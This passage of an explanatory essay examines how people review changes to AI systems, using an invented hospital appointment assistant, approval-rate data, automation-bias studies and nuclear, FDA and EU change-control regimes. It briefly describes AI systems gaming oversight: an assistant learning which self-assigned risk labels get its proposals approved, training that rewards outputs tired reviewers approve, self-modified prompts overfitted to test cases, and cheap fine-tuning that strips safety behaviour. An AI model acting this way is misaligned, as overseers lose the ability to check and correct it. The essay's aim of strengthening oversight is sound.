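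The tasks also differ. A permission prompt takes seconds to answer and interrupts someone doing something else, whereas the invented reviewer's job is to review changes, and she has 48 minutes for each. But the testers faced a plainly dangerous command, while a bad update may look reasonable until it runs with one hospital's local settings. The reviewer could catch obvious faults much more often than the testers did and still miss many subtle ones.

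The objection about stakes applies less to figures from ordinary use, because Claude Code's users work on their own projects. They refuse only 3% of permission prompts, which might be correct, since most commands are harmless. But 62% of users have at some point turned the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

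The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. A plan covers everything the agent intends to do, and users see it when they are free to think about it, whereas a single command often makes sense only as a step in something larger. This suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with dozens of small ones. It doesn't show that they are better at catching danger, because a user may reject a safe plan to get a different design. For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real users depend on, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

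Hospitals have long used prescribing software that frequently warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses, and lets them override the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts.

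An override can be correct. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists and doctors checked overrides against guidelines and patients' records, and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate. The proportion was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts, but between 14.3% and 57% for alerts about prescribing to older patients. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that when most alerts are false, doctors get into the habit of overriding them and then miss the true ones too.

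Researchers call this decline alert fatigue, and it can spread from one type of alert to another, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. The review cites a study of two large academic medical centres where the override rate for drug-allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. The rate could also have risen because the alerts got worse, and the figures alone don't show which explanation is right. Either way, an organisation that sends its reviewers many needless warnings should expect them to approve more changes despite a warning, including some where the warning was justified.

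### Deference to automated advice

Reviewers of AI changes often see an automated assessment, such as a risk score or a note that the change passed its tests, before they form their own opinion. Automation bias is the tendency to follow such assessments even when other information contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation, and some of the clearest measurements now come from radiology.

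Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The study, from 2023, found the following accuracy:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
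|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's advice was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers the study's internal validity strong but warns against applying its figures directly to practice. The AI system was simulated, and the radiologists had just seen it give ten correct answers in a row, which tends to make people trust a system before it starts making mistakes.

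A pilot study from July 2026 used a commercial AI tool instead. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret mammograms without the tool and then, six weeks later, with it. The final test set had 60 cases. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the tool and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that the readers also looked a little less closely at those images when they had the tool, with slightly fewer and shorter fixations.

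False alarms did not mislead these readers in the same way. Of the healthy cases that the AI wrongly flagged, they cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. By contrast, Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced radiologists readily followed suggestions that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was. The type of advice may explain the difference. Dratsch's simulated system gave a single assessment of the whole case, while the commercial tool marked regions with scores as low as 10 out of 100, which readers could easily learn to dismiss.

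When people review AI changes, a missing warning may be more dangerous than a false one. If an automated check runs first and finds nothing, the reviewer may look less closely at the changes where her judgement matters most. Telling her that the check is unreliable may not prevent this. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

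### Losing the skill to judge

The outpatient manager in the invented hospital can judge a booking rule because she once booked patients herself. If the assistant does all the booking for five years, her successor may never have booked a patient. That successor could be alert and sceptical of automated advice and still not see why a rule is bad.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than a person can examine them, and keeps asking for approval, so the person falls back on rules of thumb. Because the agent does the work, the person also gets less practice and loses the skill and awareness they would need to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which a more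 capable system leaves its operator less prepared for the rare occasions when it fails.

Developers often use people's approvals as evidence that an AI system works well, and may train on them. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds fluent, training can favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then check those outputs less carefully, so their approvals are even weaker evidence. This can happen without anyone intending it, wherever a developer rewards approval as a substitute for well-checked work.

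There is good evidence that overseers rely on rules of thumb. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), as Mitchell and colleagues report it, found that experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests (small automated checks of individual parts). The evidence for lasting damage is thinner. It includes self-reports, studies of other kinds of automation, and a brain-recording study of people who used AI to write essays. Mitchell and colleagues report no measured fall in overseers' detection rates over months of work with agents, and they describe the training loop as a potential one.

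They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a long plan is under way. This difference explains why adapting is harder, but does not show that people will fail to adapt. They also argue that better explanations and logs may not solve the problem, because the same tired person has to read the explanations, which can themselves be wrong. This second argument has more experimental support, given how the radiologists responded to confident but incorrect ratings.

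If the skill argument is right, it applies most strongly to central reviewers. The manager of a single hospital can still get practice by spending a morning at the booking desk, but the twelve central reviewers would have to get it at a hospital someone else manages, while changes wait in their queue.

### What improves detection

Having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down both have a poor record of helping people find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists them among seven experimental changes that Wolfe and other researchers tried. Only one of the seven helped, inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, among the long stretches where targets were rare. Searchers then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms, as one would expect from a lower criterion. The evidence on slowing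 down is mixed, since Caruso and colleagues cite another experiment in which forced delays reduced the shift. An organisation could imitate the bursts by seeding reviews with harmless test items that look like bad changes, though these also test the reviewers and need care.

Accountability probably helps, but there is little direct evidence. Thomas Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that people who feel responsible for their own decisions may show less automation bias, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, but this was a recommendation that his experiment didn't test. Laboratory studies of motivation offer some support. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that both factors reduced people's tendency to miss rare targets, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that extra reward for rare targets helped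 people find them quickly and accurately. However, when reward favored one target and frequency favored another, frequency had the stronger influence. So Anthropic's testers might have caught more dangerous commands if their own work had been at risk, but they probably still wouldn't have been reliable.

An organisation can also give its reviewers bad incentives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that no one approve a change if they benefit from its approval, and that employers drop output targets that penalise careful checking. The software company that told its engineers to double their merged pull requests set such a target. In the invented hospitals, a reviewer whose bonus depends on a short queue has a reason to approve whenever she is unsure.

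Knowledge of the case helps with some failures more than others. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but professional training did not measurably help people catch rare problems. Local context can also keep reviewers from rejecting good changes. One of the most common reasons doctors overrode drug alerts was that the patient had tolerated the drug before, which the alerts often didn't take into account. Similarly, a central reviewer has reason to approve a hospital's booking rule if they can see that the hospital has run a similar one safely for a year.

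A simple way to protect a reviewer's judgement from automated advice is to have her record her own view before she sees the advice. Mitchell and colleagues list this among their remedies, along with regular practice at the underlying task without AI, scheduled breaks, and reviewing a completed unit of work as a whole. They also cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so employers may have to require these measures.

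Grouping changes can also help because reviewers would meet faults in a much larger share of their decisions. If the invented hospitals bundled their 600 weekly changes into 60 groups of ten, nearly one group in ten would contain a bad change. But a bad change is easier to overlook among nine good ones, and rejecting the group would delay the good ones too. Bundling makes most sense for changes that work together, such as a new clinic's opening hours, booking rules and reminder messages, because a reviewer can then spot conflicts between them.

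The other way to make faults less rare in the queue is to remove harmless changes from it. Suppose the hospitals could identify 500 minor changes a week that contained only one of the six bad ones. The twelve reviewers would have nearly five hours for each of the remaining 100. At 90% detection and 3% false refusal, they would stop 4.5 bad changes and refuse about 3 good ones, so most of their refusals would be right. They would still stop fewer bad changes than the 5.4 they could stop by reviewing all 600 at the same detection rate, because the bad change among the 500 would go through without review.

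The smaller queue is therefore safer only if reviewers catch less than 75% of bad changes when they review everything. The radiologists found 70% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, which is below that threshold, and 88% in the concentrated session. At those rates, reviewers would stop 4.4 bad changes a week with the smaller queue and 4.2 with the full queue. Even this small advantage is probably overstated, because half the cases in the concentrated session were positive, compared with one in twenty here. Because the margin is so narrow, whether the smaller queue is safer depends mainly on how well the hospitals choose the 500 changes that no person will review.

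## Deciding which changes a person must approve

Whoever chooses the 500 changes that no person will review has to do it quickly, because choosing them would save no time if it took as long as reviewing them. A quick look can show how much harm a change could do if it were bad, but rarely whether the change is good. The possible harm depends mainly on the change's consequences, how easily staff can reverse it, how new it is, and how many deployments it reaches.

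A rough formula combines these features. Let $p$ be the chance that a change is faulty, $n$ the number of deployments it reaches, $h$ the harm a fault does at each deployment per day, and $T$ the days until someone notices and undoes it. The expected harm is

$$E = p \times n \times h \times T$$

Suppose a new reminder text at one hospital has a 1% chance of a fault that makes two patients a day miss their visits, and staff would need three days to notice and correct it. The expected harm is 0.06 missed visits, or 12 if the developer sends the same text to all 200 hospitals. A stored note at one hospital with a 1% chance of sending one patient a day to the wrong building looks milder, but if nobody would notice for 60 days, its expected harm is 0.6, ten times that of the reminder at one hospital. The chance of a fault, the daily harm, the time to correct it and the number of hospitals affected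 are multiplied together, so a change can look mild in three of these respects and still be dangerous because of the fourth.

In practice $p$ and $T$ are hard to fill in. Nobody has a fault rate for a kind of change that no hospital has tried, and $T$ assumes that the harm stops when staff restore the old version, which is no help to a patient whose cancer referral has lapsed. A score that adds up the four features has a similar weakness, because good marks on three can hide a terrible mark on the fourth. It is safer to ask a separate question about each feature and let one bad answer send the change to a person. For the invented hospitals, the results might look like this:

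| Change | Worst plausible result | Undoing it | Tried before? | Hospitals | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelt ward name | A confused visitor | Minutes | Often | 1 | Approved in advance |
| Send reminders three days before a visit instead of two | A few missed visits | Minutes | At many hospitals | 1 | Approved in advance, within limits |
| Let the assistant cancel visits without asking staff | An ill patient loses a visit | The slot may be gone | Never here | 1 | Full review |
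| Widen the range of messages treated as urgent | Emergency slots fill up | Days, across all sites | Never | 200 | Full review |

A pre-authorised change may go ahead because it fits limits a person approved earlier. The outpatient manager could decide, for example, that reminders may go out one to four days before a visit, that the timing may change at most once a week, and that staff must be able to restore the old setting. Any adjustment within those limits takes effect without her separate approval. She makes one decision instead of dozens, but if she sets the limits badly, every bad change that fits them will take effect. She keeps final authority only as long as she can withdraw the pre-authorisation.

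### How nuclear plants sort their changes

American nuclear plants have sorted changes in this way for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a reactor partly on the basis of its safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents its owner has analysed. A regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59 determines which later changes the owner may make without asking the NRC. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of 10 CFR 50.59* (2016), the owner's staff work through these steps:

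1. They check whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence, and whether some other regulation covers it.
2. They screen it, by asking whether it adversely affects a design function, meaning a job that the safety analysis relies on some part of the plant to do. If it doesn't, the change "screens out", and they record why and go ahead.
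3. If it does, they write an evaluation against eight criteria.
4. If the change meets none of the eight, the owner may make it. If it meets even one, the owner must first obtain a licence amendment from the NRC.

The full text of the criteria is in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations. In plainer words, with invented counterparts for the appointment assistant, they ask:

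| Would the change... | Invented counterpart |
|---|---|
| make an analysed accident more than minimally more frequent? | Will the assistant overlook more urgent messages? |
| make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction? | Will the handover to a nurse fail more often? |
| make the consequences of an analysed accident more than minimally worse? | Will a patient whose urgent message goes astray wait longer for help? |
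| make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse? | Will a failed handover affect more patients? |
| create the possibility of a different type of accident? | Could the assistant show one patient's visits to another? |
| create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result? | Could a failed handover now cancel a visit instead of delaying it? |
| exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material? | Does it raise the number of visits the assistant may cancel in a day? |
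| depart from the method of evaluation behind the safety analysis? | Did the developer test it by a method that the hospital has never accepted? |

*NRC May I?* (Lochbaum, 2014), a critique for the Union of Concerned Scientists, gives examples of how the eight questions work. An owner who repaints the control room a different colour can probably answer "no" to all of them. But if the new paint gives off toxic fumes at 100°F, a temperature the room might reach during an accident, the owner may need approval. The last question prevents an owner from switching methods of analysis to get a different answer. If a complex computer analysis showed that a safety pump must deliver 5,000 gallons a minute, the owner can't use a cruder calculation to justify a pump that delivers 400.

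According to the NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021), a chapter of its inspection manual, the evaluation is meant to find changes that might affect the basis for the licence, so that the NRC can confirm beforehand that they are safe. The evaluation therefore determines only who decides on a change, and even a real improvement needs a licence amendment if it meets one of the criteria, for example because it could cause a new type of malfunction.

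Anyone who wants to copy this system would first need something like the safety analysis report, because all eight criteria refer to it and few AI deployments have an equivalent. Nobody can apply the "more than a minimal increase" test until somebody has written down how the assistant can hurt patients and how often it does so now. The criteria also don't cover how easily the owner could reverse a change or, because each evaluation concerns one plant, how many deployments the change affects. The hospitals would have to add questions about both.

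### How many changes pass each step

In 2015, NRC staff estimated that each operating reactor produces about 475 screenings a year, which lead to about 5 evaluations, for a national total of about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year. The eight criteria alone led to about one licence amendment per site every ten years. Over the same period, a site with one reactor would produce about 4,750 screenings and 50 evaluations.

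So the owner decides on nearly everything. Most changes at a nuclear plant may be minor, or engineers may redesign a change until they can honestly answer "no" to every question. But an amendment takes time and money, so some of those answers could also be wrong. The totals don't show which explanation is right, and the NRC relies on inspections to find out. Inspectors from its regional offices examine samples of the owners' sorting decisions, and inspectors based at the plants check modifications every year. In one case, an owner screened a plan to install a flood outlet device and concluded that it needed no evaluation. Inspectors later reviewed the records and agreed.

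The audit is about the quality of this oversight, but it doesn't give the share of decisions that inspectors check or the share they find to be wrong. Lochbaum wrote that inspectors check under 1% of the evaluations and had found dozens of violations in recent years. His percentage probably includes screenings, because American reactors produce only about 500 full evaluations a year. Checking 1% of those would cover about five, too few to yield dozens of violations in a short time, while 1% of all 49,000 decisions would be 490.

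Lochbaum suggests that each violation may stand for 99 others that nobody has seen. That would be a fair estimate if inspectors sampled changes at random, but if they look first at the riskiest ones, the unchecked changes should contain proportionally fewer violations. A violation also doesn't necessarily mean a dangerous change, because an owner can commit one by skipping a required analysis of a safe change. But Lochbaum's broader complaint is reasonable. After decades of practice, owners were still missorting changes, and inspectors saw only a small fraction of the owners' decisions.

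The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that inspectors had trouble with the rule. Staff said the official guidance contained too few examples of violations and didn't clearly define "more than minimal". One inspector with over ten years' experience went back to the original rulemaking documents to find out what the phrase meant. The office responsible for the process considered the same guidance the best available, and didn't know about the other complaints. Some experienced inspectors had received no formal training on the rule since qualifying. Owners must also send the NRC a summary of their changes at least every two years, but the NRC decided to stop reviewing these summaries from October 2016 because it considered inspections enough.

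Some of the pressure to improve came from events at San Onofre, a California plant whose owner applied the 50.59 process when it replaced two reactors' steam generators. A tube in one of the new generators leaked in January 2012, and neither reactor ran again. A full licence review might also have missed the flaw. After the Inspector General investigated, the NRC reminded owners of its position on the rule and gave inspectors an online refresher course. The word "replacement" can make a new design sound routine. A hospital might also propose to "replace" a booking rule with one that works quite differently.

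### Plans that approve changes before they exist

The nuclear process starts when someone has a change in mind, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices seek permission much earlier. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. A significant later change generally requires a new submission, which suits software poorly when its makers expect to retrain it. In 2019 the FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future changes for the FDA to review with the device. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022.

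FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends a plan in three parts. The December 2024 edition has the same structure and describes each part in detail.

The *description of modifications* lists the planned changes. FDA asks for a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer must state whether people or software will install them, how often it expects them, and whether every device will receive the same version. If a change will differ between hospitals, the manufacturer must also explain which local conditions would justify the difference.

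In the *modification protocol*, the manufacturer describes which data it will collect for each change and how it will retrain the model, test the result and tell users. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the model's developers. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it records the result and leaves the change out.

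The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, compared with the unmodified device. It then covers how one change would affect another, and what would happen if the manufacturer made all of them.

The invented limits on reminder times are a small example of this pattern, since they name one change and set a range for it. To complete the plan, the manager would also need a test with a pass mark, such as no rise in missed visits during a two-week trial, and a paragraph on how the reminder time affects other booking rules.

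A plan must keep a device within its intended use and should generally keep it within its approved indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is approved for. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, give examples from the August 2025 edition of the guidance. A plan may cover retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not adding a claim that the monitor can predict something. A plan for a tool that examines skin lesions may cover support for more smartphones with good enough cameras, but not adding heat imaging or offering the tool directly to patients. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model. The FDA will consider plans in which software installs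 changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers define clear boundaries for such updates.

Once the FDA has authorised a plan, the manufacturer can make a change without a new submission if the plan lists the change and the manufacturer has followed the protocol. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and in most cases the manufacturer will need a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device may legally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can then seek seizure or an injunction.

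Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of ill and healthy patients it classifies correctly). No patient's data could appear in both the retraining set and the test set. The new version also had to do no worse than the old one in subgroups of patients, so an update that improved the average but did worse in some subgroups would fail.

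Few manufacturers have taken up the idea. In a research letter, Patryk Dabek and colleagues found authorised plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, as reported by Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of those plans, 72% included all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a way of notifying users and an impact assessment. The researchers call the low use a possible missed opportunity and say its causes are unknown. In the FDA's webinar on the subject, *Final Guidance* (2025), officials stressed that plans are optional.

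Part of the explanation may be that a useful plan is hard to write. Manufacturers can add a plan to a device already on sale, but when they submit it they must know which changes they will want and how they will prove that each one works. An appointment assistant would probably be harder to plan for than a device that reads one kind of scan, because the hospitals keep thinking of new things for it to do. The adoption figures also don't show whether changes made under a plan are as safe as changes the FDA reviews one at a time. Finding out would require comparing faults in the two groups, and 43 plans, the oldest from 2023, give little to compare.

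### Substantial modifications in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act also combines a sorting test with approval in advance. Its legal category of high-risk AI systems includes many uses in medicine, hiring and policing. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider (roughly the developer in the hospital example) must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

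A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by predefining a change in the first one and recording it in the technical documentation. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how much detail this requires. A provider could write "periodic retraining to improve performance", or name the data, the test and the pass mark. The first version would exempt almost any retraining, so how much the exemption covers depends on how strictly assessors read these descriptions. The article treats the FDA's plan as the most developed model for writing them. It also notes that "substantial modification" has no direct equivalent in the EU's medical device law, so a manufacturer may have to classify the same update under two different legal tests.

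Operators also need to know what counts as a substantial modification, because under the Act an operator that makes one to a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. A hospital could do this by accident if it made a major local change that it thought was only a change of settings.

For general-purpose models, such as the large language model that an appointment assistant might run on, the European Commission's guidelines use a numerical threshold instead. A company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. This test is easy to apply and leaves little room for dispute, but the computing power used for a change may have little to do with its consequences. A short round of extra training can remove a model's safety behaviour using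 a tiny fraction of the original computing power, and editing a prompt requires no training at all. The threshold may be a sensible way to decide who must submit paperwork to regulators, but it would be a poor way to choose which changes a hospital reviewer should see.

The EU rules have little practical record so far. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products under other EU safety laws, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

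### What sorting would save the hospitals

Suppose the invented hospitals adopt a sort with questions like the nuclear ones. It sends 5% of the 600 weekly changes, or 30, to a reviewer who spends two hours on each. Reviewers also pick 5% of the other 570 at random for a half-hour spot check. The weekly load is

$$30 \times 2 + 28.5 \times 0.5 \approx 74 \text{ hours}$$

Reviewing all 600 changes would take 300 hours at half an hour each, or 480 hours at the usual 48 minutes. Two reviewers could just about cover 74 hours of review, but they would need a third to keep the queue from building up.

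If 6 of the 600 changes are bad and the sort misroutes one bad change in ten, 0.6 a week escapes full review, or about 31 a year. How many of these a person ever looks at depends on how much of the saved time the hospitals put into spot checks:

| Review outside the 30 | Total hours per week | Misrouted bad changes a person sees per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour on 5% | 74 | 1.6 |
| Half an hour on 20% | 117 | 6 |
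| Half an hour on all 570 | 345 | 31 |

Even the reviewing in the bottom row takes less time than the twelve reviewers already spend. An organisation can sort changes by risk and still have people read the minor ones. If it leaves them unread, it has chosen to save the cost of reviewing them.

Reviewers of the 30 changes would be less likely to overlook faults than before, because nearly one change in five would be bad. If they caught 90% of the bad changes among the 30, they would stop 4.9 of the 6 bad changes each week. Reviewers who checked all 600 would need to catch 81% of the bad changes to do as well.

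These figures depend heavily on an ambitious assumption, that the sort misroutes only one bad change in ten. The sort would have to flag 5.4 of the 6 bad changes but only about 25 of the 594 good ones, or 4%. The reviewers in the earlier example caught 90% of bad changes and wrongly refused 3% of good ones, with 48 minutes for each change. A one-minute sort can come close to that only if bad changes cluster in kinds that are easy to recognise, such as new permissions and cancellation rules. If bad changes were spread evenly over all kinds, a queue with 5% of all changes would contain only 5% of the bad ones, and the other 5.7 bad changes a week would escape full review.

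The hospitals can test the sorting questions before they rely on them. They can apply the questions to the original proposals for the bad changes they know about from the past year, and count how many would have gone to full review. This will probably overstate how well the sort works, since it leaves out faults that nobody has found. Some misrouting would be harmless. A sort that misses wrong ward names but catches every dangerous cancellation rule works well enough, so the hospitals should weigh the misses by the harm they did.

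Once the sort is in use, checkers will learn only slowly from spot checks how well it works. Spot checks at a 5% rate would include one or two misrouted bad changes a year, and none in about one year out of five. Checkers can learn more by asking whether each sampled change should have gone to full review, as NRC inspectors do when they check an owner's "no" answers. A risky change that skipped full review is a warning even if it turned out to be good, and the sort will let through many more risky changes than bad ones.

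### When the proposer does the sorting

In all three regimes, the body that wants the change also decides whether it needs approval. The owner of a nuclear plant answers the eight questions, the device manufacturer decides whether its plan covers an update, and the European provider judges whether its own modification is substantial. Regulators accept this because the proposer knows the change best, and because sorting every change themselves would bring back much of the workload they wanted to avoid. (Some regulators go further and let a company's own delegates give the approval, as discussed under dividing approval.) The danger is that the proposer would rather not wait for approval, and can avoid waiting by classifying the change as one that doesn't need it.

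The nuclear rule counters this by requiring the owner to record why a change needed no amendment, and to keep the records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. An inspector can challenge the reasoning years later, which gives the engineer who writes it some reason to be careful. A hospital could require the same in two sentences. But records deter careless sorting only if someone reads a fair share of them, and the NRC's experience suggests that reading them is one of the first things an organisation gives up when short of time.

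Sorting AI changes by what they touch is safer than sorting them by how the proposer describes them. Software can compare the old and new versions and list every altered permission, tool and prompt line. If an edit called "friendlier reminder wording" also lets the assistant cancel visits, that new permission alone should send the edit to a person for approval. This check matters most when an assistant proposes changes to itself, because an assistant that writes both a proposal and its risk label may learn which labels get its proposals through, even if nobody intends it to. Comparing versions works less well for weights, since a reviewer can learn almost nothing from a list of altered numbers. Retraining should therefore go to full review unless an earlier plan covers it.

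The questions should leave little room for interpretation. If an inspector with ten years' experience had to research the meaning of "more than minimal", a busy clerk cannot apply it consistently. A question such as "Can the assistant now cancel a visit that it couldn't cancel before?" has a definite answer. Precise questions will miss some dangerous changes that nobody thought to ask about, so the hospitals also need a rule that any change the questions don't clearly cover goes to a person.

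The sorting questions are approval rules too, so they need the same protection as the changes they sort. The FDA says a change to the plan itself will generally need a new submission. Similarly, any change to the hospitals' sorting rules should go to full review, however minor it looks.

### Large changes in small pieces

The outpatient manager once refused a rule that would cancel any visit a patient failed to confirm. Staff who still want the rule could propose it in parts. They could ask the assistant to request confirmation of every visit, then a week later have it mark unconfirmed visits as "provisional", and a week after that let it offer provisional slots to other patients when a clinic is full. Each step looks minor, and the last seems to concern only the waiting list, but together they bring back much of the rule she refused. This can also happen without anyone intending it, since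 each request may come from a different colleague with a sensible reason.

Small steps can also add up when each is a genuine adjustment. Suppose a sort lets through any change that raises the rate of missed visits by no more than 1% of its current level. If each of a hospital's 156 local changes in a year raised the rate by the full 1%, the rate would rise to $1.01^{156}$, or about 4.7, times its starting level without any change breaking the rule. This is the worst case, but staff would be unlikely to notice it early. At a hospital with 50 missed visits a week, a 1% rise is one extra missed visit every two weeks, which is far too small to detect.

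Small increases can add up without review when the baseline moves. The nuclear rule treats the safety analysis report as already including the changes an owner has evaluated since its last update. Each new change is therefore compared with the plant as it now stands, and last year's "minimal" increase becomes part of this year's baseline. The FDA's protocol avoids this by requiring a comparison with the original device as well as the latest version. The hospitals could do the same by measuring each change against the last configuration that a person reviewed as a whole. If a person had to review any change that took the total increase above 5%, a run of 1% increases would trigger review at the fifth change. Statistical limits on accumulated loss can enforce such a ceiling automatically.

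A change can also spread gradually to more deployments, as when 80 hospitals copy a prompt line from one another. The developer could count how many hospitals use the same line and send it back for full review once the count passes, say, ten.

### Small changes that interact

Two changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. Suppose a hospital shortens follow-up visits from 20 minutes to 15, which suits most patients. Another change, proposed by a different clinic, tells the assistant to book every returning patient as a follow-up. Patients who need an interpreter used to get a longer first-visit slot each time, and now they get 15 minutes. A reviewer who saw only one proposal would have little reason to refuse it.

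Checking every combination of changes is impossible, because one hospital's 156 changes in a year form 12,090 pairs and even more groups of three. The FDA asks for a limited number of planned changes so that the manufacturer can assess how each affects the others. Hospitals that make three unplanned changes a week can't do that, but most pairs of changes are unrelated. Correcting a misspelt ward name, for example, won't affect the length of a follow-up. If the sort records which clinics, slots and groups of patients each change affects, software can find the few earlier changes that overlap with a new one and show them to the reviewer.

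The nuclear rule compares each new change with the plant as it stands, so engineers should notice when the change conflicts with something they altered last year. The hospitals need to compare any change that affects patients' care with both the original and the current design, because using only the original could miss such conflicts and using only the current one misses the slow accumulation of changes.

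They also need someone to review the whole configuration from time to time, because some changes will interact even though nobody recorded them as related. If a reviewer spent four hours a year at each of the 200 hospitals reading all of its prompts, permissions and stored notes, that would take 800 hours a year, or about 15 a week. With the 74 hours of sorted review, the weekly total would be about 89 hours, less than a fifth of the original 480.

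## Putting automated tests and reviewers before the human decision

With the sort in place, people read about 60 of the invented hospitals' 600 weekly changes, and the rest take effect unread. Software could check every change, using either a fixed test whose pass mark a person approved in advance or an AI reviewer, a model that passes each proposal, blocks it or refers it to a person.

### A pass mark set in advance

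The FDA's change control plans use fixed tests for changes that a manufacturer can describe beforehand. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a similar rule for changes that an AI agent writes for itself, which nobody can list in advance. Suppose the appointment assistant rewrites its own prompt in order to book more patients correctly at the first attempt. Under Lonkar's rule, the hospital would proceed like this:

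1. Before any testing, a person decides what must improve, what must not get worse, and by how much. First-attempt bookings might have to rise by five percentage points, while recognition of urgent messages may fall by no more than one.
2. The hospital freezes the proposed version, so the assistant can't keep adjusting it.
3. The old and new versions handle the same fresh cases, which played no part in writing the change.
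4. The new version must beat the current one by the set margin, after an allowance for luck. On each protected ability, it must also come within the set loss of a fixed reference version.
5. It must pass every mandatory check, such as a list of permitted tools. A high score can't make up for a failure here.
6. It runs on a limited share of traffic, and becomes permanent only if it meets criteria that the hospital fixed beforehand.

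The cases have to be new because an assistant that tries enough versions on the same cases will eventually find one that happens to suit them. If it sees the results and revises its prompt, the revised version needs new cases. If the evidence is too weak to decide, the hospital keeps the old version.

Lonkar's paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, with statistical simulations but no test on a real agent. Its separation of roles is still useful. The assistant can propose any change, but it can't choose the test, the pass mark or the cases.

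### How many cases a test needs

Suppose each version gets a score between 0 and 1 on every case, so that two versions differ by at most 1. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent measurements is likely to stray from the true value. If $\alpha$ is the error allowed and $t$ is the margin, a single idealised comparison needs

$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{t^2}$$

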